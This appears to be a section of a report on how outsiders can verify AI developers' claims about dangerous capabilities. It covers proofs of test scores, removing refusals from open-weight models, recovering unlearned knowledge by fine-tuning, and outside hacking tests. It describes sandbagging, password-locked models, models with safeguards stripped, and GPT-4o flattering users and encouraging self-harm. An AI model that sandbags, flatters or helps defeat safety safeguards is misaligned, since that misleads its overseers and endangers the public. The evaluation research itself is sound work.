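With 30 checks, the proofs would take 15 days instead of 1,000. If 10% of the responses were fake, which could change the score by up to ten percentage points, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching the developer. If 1% were fake, the chance would be 26%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching large frauds but would often miss a small one, which might be enough to move a score across a nearby threshold.

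Tests that involve tools are harder still to verify. In a hacking test, the model's next step depends on what a command line or a website returns, and a proof about the model doesn't cover that output. The developer would need a separate way to show that the tools' responses were genuine.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that privacy-preserving tools of this kind would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. Enclaves seem closer to practical use for a frontier model because the model can run at close to its normal speed.

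| Method | What it would show | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | The developer had these weights by a certain date | That the test ran, unless an auditor repeats it |
| Commitment with an enclave | This program ran on these weights and gave this score | The chip's manufacturer and the security of the machine |
| Commitment with a zero-knowledge proof | The same, for the parts that the proof covers | The mathematics and its translation into equations |

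### What a valid proof would leave open

All three methods identify a model by its fingerprint, which doesn't show how the developer made it. To prove that it made a helpful-only version by training the released model in a particular way, the developer would also have to prove the training, which takes much more computation than a test.

A developer could also run a test several times and prove only the lowest score. If a model gets 45% of questions right on average and takes ten tests of 200 new questions each, its lowest score will typically be about 40%, which the developer could truthfully prove. To rule this out, the developer would have to announce each test beforehand and report every result.

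The larger gap is elicitation, because a signed score doesn't show whether the test brought out the model's full ability. An enclave will sign the score even if the model had poor instructions, no tools and too little time, or if it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained, if tested without the password, would yield valid proofs of scores far below their real ability.

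Somebody has to try to beat a proven score to find out whether it is near the model's limit. A tester with AL2 access could do this by fine-tuning the committed model on examples from the dangerous task, giving it better tools, and running the same test again.

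## What can anyone check when the weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can remove the refusals and try to beat the developer's scores. Success would refute a claim about what the model can't do, and failure after a serious attempt would give the claim some support. Neither result would show which tests the developer ran before release.

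Having the weights also avoids several practical problems with testing through an API. The developer can't change or withdraw the tester's copy, close the tester's account or put a classifier in front of the model. The tester can read token probabilities, which many closed APIs no longer provide. Two groups can also compare hashes of their files to check that they have the same model.

### How an outside check works

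The tester compares the released model with a version that doesn't refuse.

1. The tester measures the released model's refusal rate, its scores on harmless work and its score on the dangerous-capability test.
2. The tester makes a version without refusals, or downloads one that somebody else has made.
3. The tester confirms that this version complies, using requests as serious as those in the dangerous-capability test.
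4. The tester repeats the harmless tests to find out whether the model's abilities survived.
5. The tester runs the dangerous-capability test on the new version under the same conditions as before, then tries to raise the score with better tools, more attempts or training on similar tasks.

Standard sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and StrongREJECT, are an incomplete test of compliance because they mostly concern common crimes. A model that answers those might still refuse a question about a biological weapon. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write new questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, then used a safety classifier to discard any that looked safe, which left 1,111 questions.

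Checking whether removing the safeguards damaged the model matters just as much. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a model's safeguards as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied readily but may have been too damaged to help anyone. A tenth is still a generous allowance for judging a developer's claim. A model that scored 60% could drop to 54%, and those six points could decide whether a model near a capability threshold crosses it.

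If the model does worse on harmless tasks after its refusals are removed, the tester should try another way of removing them. A high score on dangerous tasks is still evidence of dangerous capability when the model is slightly damaged, because the damage is unlikely to have raised the score.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues, at FAR.AI, released free software that automates most of this procedure. They wanted a single number for how well a model can help with harmful requests, which they call its effective dangerous capability:

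effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The compliance rate comes from their new questions, and the accuracy comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Bowen and colleagues also used. The software takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused in a written reply. The "safety gap" is how much a model's effective dangerous capability changes when someone removes its safeguards.

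The researchers applied this to five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. They fine-tuned all ten models to remove refusals. They also removed refusals by editing the weights directly in every model except the largest Llama.

Accuracy on biology rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removal raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5% to up to 95%. The table combines the reported accuracies with compliance rates of 4% before removal and 95% after, to show how the increase in compliance affects the measure.

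| Model | Refusals intact | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama (55% accuracy) | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Largest Llama (85% accuracy) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The two models look almost equally harmless until their refusals are removed, which reveals the difference in what they know. In both families, the researchers found that the measure stayed low and roughly flat for most released models, while the gap widened as models got larger. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was an exception, complying much more often than other models in its family even before it was modified.

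The measure is flawed at the low end because a model that knows no biology would still score about 0.24 at 95% compliance. It would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. The smallest Llama's score of 0.52 is therefore less alarming than it looks.

Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that the formula assumes a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in WMDP. If it isn't, the measure is too high. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

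Their most useful result for other testers is that fine-tuning damaged the models in a way the multiple-choice scores had not shown. On 100 harmless trivia questions graded by another model, the fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The versions with directly edited weights did about as well as the originals.

The results support one of the developers' claims, that most of the released models rarely comply with dangerous requests. Alibaba had reported low compliance for Qwen 2.5, though for requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, not weapons. The toolkit neither confirms nor refutes Meta's claim that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, because a multiple-choice exam can't measure uplift. As far as the researchers knew, Meta had not removed the refusals before testing.

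### Tampering with weights as a test method

Researchers also modify a model's weights to check whether an ability is gone or only suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to forget hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They saved eight snapshots from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

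They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five used specially designed prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and the best snapshot from three of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
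| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only prompt the rerouted model would have concluded that it knew almost no hazardous biology, since its score of 28% is close to guessing. A short round of fine-tuning restored nearly all of that knowledge. The model trained for tamper resistance seems to have resisted fine-tuning, but that training had badly damaged it. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

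Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how well new jailbreaks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, this held for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a clever user could get from a model, and developers of closed models could make this estimate before release. On the original Llama, however, a prompt attack did slightly better than any of the tampering.

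All the models in these experiments came from one small Llama, so they are limited evidence for a general rule. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the attack that worked best against it, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least nine-tenths of its MMLU-Pro score. This included five models with defences designed to make their safeguards harder to defeat.

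Outsiders have been able to refute claims about those defences, for example. The defences' inventors often reported that a model could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defended models, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. The inventors may have tested honestly but not attacked their own work hard enough.

### What outside tests have found

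In many outside tests of recent open-weight models, testers didn't need to remove any refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. For tasks like these, testers can use the released model in place of a helpful-only version.

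The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that developed Kimi K3, planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. In the institutes' tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. The institutes compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were turned off, though those models may still have had their refusal training.

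| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes call the results preliminary.

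Moonshot has since made a claim that outsiders can compare with such results. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The earlier Kimi K3 would have met that standard, because closed models were well ahead of it. But it did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, so its release still increased the hacking capability that anyone could download.

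Moonshot also said it had removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding skills. Unlike most claims about process, this one might be checkable from the weights. If a small amount of fine-tuning restored expert hacking ability, as it restored biology knowledge in the unlearned Llamas, the hacking knowledge was probably in the weights all along. This wouldn't be certain, because a model that is very good at programming may need little extra training to become good at hacking.

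It is also unclear how well removing training data works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that filtering out whole areas of science can durably limit a model's capabilities, but also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where one version of the method was ineffective. The paper leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two share so much knowledge.

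Another new developer, Reflection AI, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that its open-weight model Beam has an average refusal rate of 88.9% on harmful requests, counting answers that steer the conversation elsewhere. Anyone can now measure this on the released model. The rate is weak evidence about misuse by someone who modifies the weights, because none of the 21 models in *TamperBench* kept its safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point came to a similar view after its pilot study of terrorist misuse found almost no guardrails in open-weight models whose refusals someone had already removed.

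OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most important model still missing an independent test. SecureBio and METR examined parts of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study, but at OpenAI's invitation. More than a year after the weights were released, no independent group appears to have published a comparable attempt to train gpt-oss for dangerous tasks, so OpenAI's conclusion that the model stays below High has been neither independently confirmed nor refuted.

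### What it would take to confirm or refute OpenAI's result

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests on the same weights because the company kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private. They would have to repeat the fine-tuning, and OpenAI attributes the strength of its own partly to a "field-leading training stack". Few other groups have comparable software, a set of in-house biology problems or a seven-figure budget for a single experiment.

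A failed attempt would therefore be weak evidence. Suppose gpt-oss could in fact reach a dangerous level, and that a university team would get it there one time in five. Suppose also that if the model couldn't reach that level, the team would mistakenly report success 1% of the time. By Kaur's method, a failure should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.81

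A success should multiply the odds by 0.2 / 0.01, or 20. Ten failures would cut the odds to about 12% of their starting value if the attempts were independent, but they wouldn't be, because teams that use the same public tools and datasets will tend to fail for the same reasons.

A team that beat OpenAI's scores would refute the company's description of them as "upper-bound capabilities". Higher scores might not refute the conclusion that gpt-oss is below High, because OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds for biology. A team could refute that conclusion without knowing the thresholds by showing directly that the model helps novices create a known biological threat, but such an experiment would be expensive and hard to run safely.

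Tools also improve, so a team that succeeded in 2026 with better software around the model would not have shown that OpenAI's August 2025 tests were careless. It would still have found a problem with the release, because a claim about the worst case for an open-weight model has to remain true for as long as people keep copies.

None of these outcomes would show what OpenAI did in 2025. METR's review is better evidence of that than any experiment on the public weights.

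### The questions and hardware that outsiders lack

Dombrowski and colleagues published their dangerous questions without the answers, so other researchers can use them to count refusals but can't check whether a model's answers are correct. They knew of no public set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. Much outside work therefore relies on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough to publish and, for that reason, far from an actual attack.

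An organisation with its own private questions can avoid the problem. SecureBio, for instance, could run its virology test on any published weights, with refusals removed, and would not need the developer to cooperate or approve its report. The result would be much more informative than a WMDP score. Readers would have to trust SecureBio's marking, as they already must when it tests closed models.

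Hardware is becoming a bigger obstacle. The Safety Gap Toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest Llama was too big for this, so the researchers wrote separate software to fine-tune a compressed copy. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. Stored in the same number format, K3.1 Pro would need about ten such machines just to hold the weights.

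Compressing a model would reduce the hardware needed to test it, and testers can rent machines. But fully checking the strongest open-weight models now takes a well-funded laboratory, so "anyone can check" is true mainly of smaller models. The same costs keep out amateur attackers, though not a hostile state or a large criminal group.

### What the access costs

An independent tester needs to be able to remove a model's refusals, run it without supervision and train it on dangerous tasks. Publishing the weights lets attackers do all of this too.

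The developer also can't recall a model with public weights after a bad test result. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testing then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone proved that gpt-oss could help a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working.

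People already misuse modified models. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Epoch ran the test as research, but anyone else could have done it with the same weights.

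Publishing weights also has benefits. Independent researchers have used DeepSeek R1 to study a model close to the frontier, and Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. These are reasonable arguments for publishing some models. Letting people check the developer's safety claims is a weaker argument, because a developer can get most of that benefit by giving vetted testers the weights several weeks before publication. If the testers find something dangerous, the developer can still decide not to publish. The British and American institutes did test Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but four days would have left little time to act on a worrying result.

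### How far the findings carry over to closed models

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could probably remove its refusals easily and leave its knowledge intact. Researchers have done this with Llama and Qwen models of very different sizes, and with gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained with many of the same methods as its closed models.

Scores carry over much less well, because open-weight models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December using a general index of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight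 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). AISI compared the models' performance with that of closed models, so its figures neither support nor contradict any claims Z.ai or DeepSeek may have made about their models' safety.

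All of these estimates use closed models that the public or the testers could access. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier, which would make the gap wider than estimated.

An open-weight model can be a poor stand-in for a closed one with the same general score. Outsiders can't test a helpful-only version of Fable 5.1, but they could remove the refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro and test that. The results wouldn't be a good guide to Fable 5.1's hacking ability, because Moonshot says it deliberately left the relevant data out of K3.1 Pro's training. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, produced complete exploits in more than half of its ExploitBench runs, and K3.1 Pro's general score is no reason to think it could do the same.

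The comparison might be more useful for biology. If K3.1 Pro without refusals did very well on a test of weapons planning, readers would have reason to question a developer's much lower reported score for a closed model of similar general ability. But if K3.1 Pro did badly, the closed model could still do far better, because models with the same overall score can have different strengths.

Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. If so, an open-weight model that seems to match a closed one will often be weaker at unfamiliar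 work, which a serious attack would require.

Even an open-weight model that was a perfect substitute for a closed one would become available later. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 that same month.
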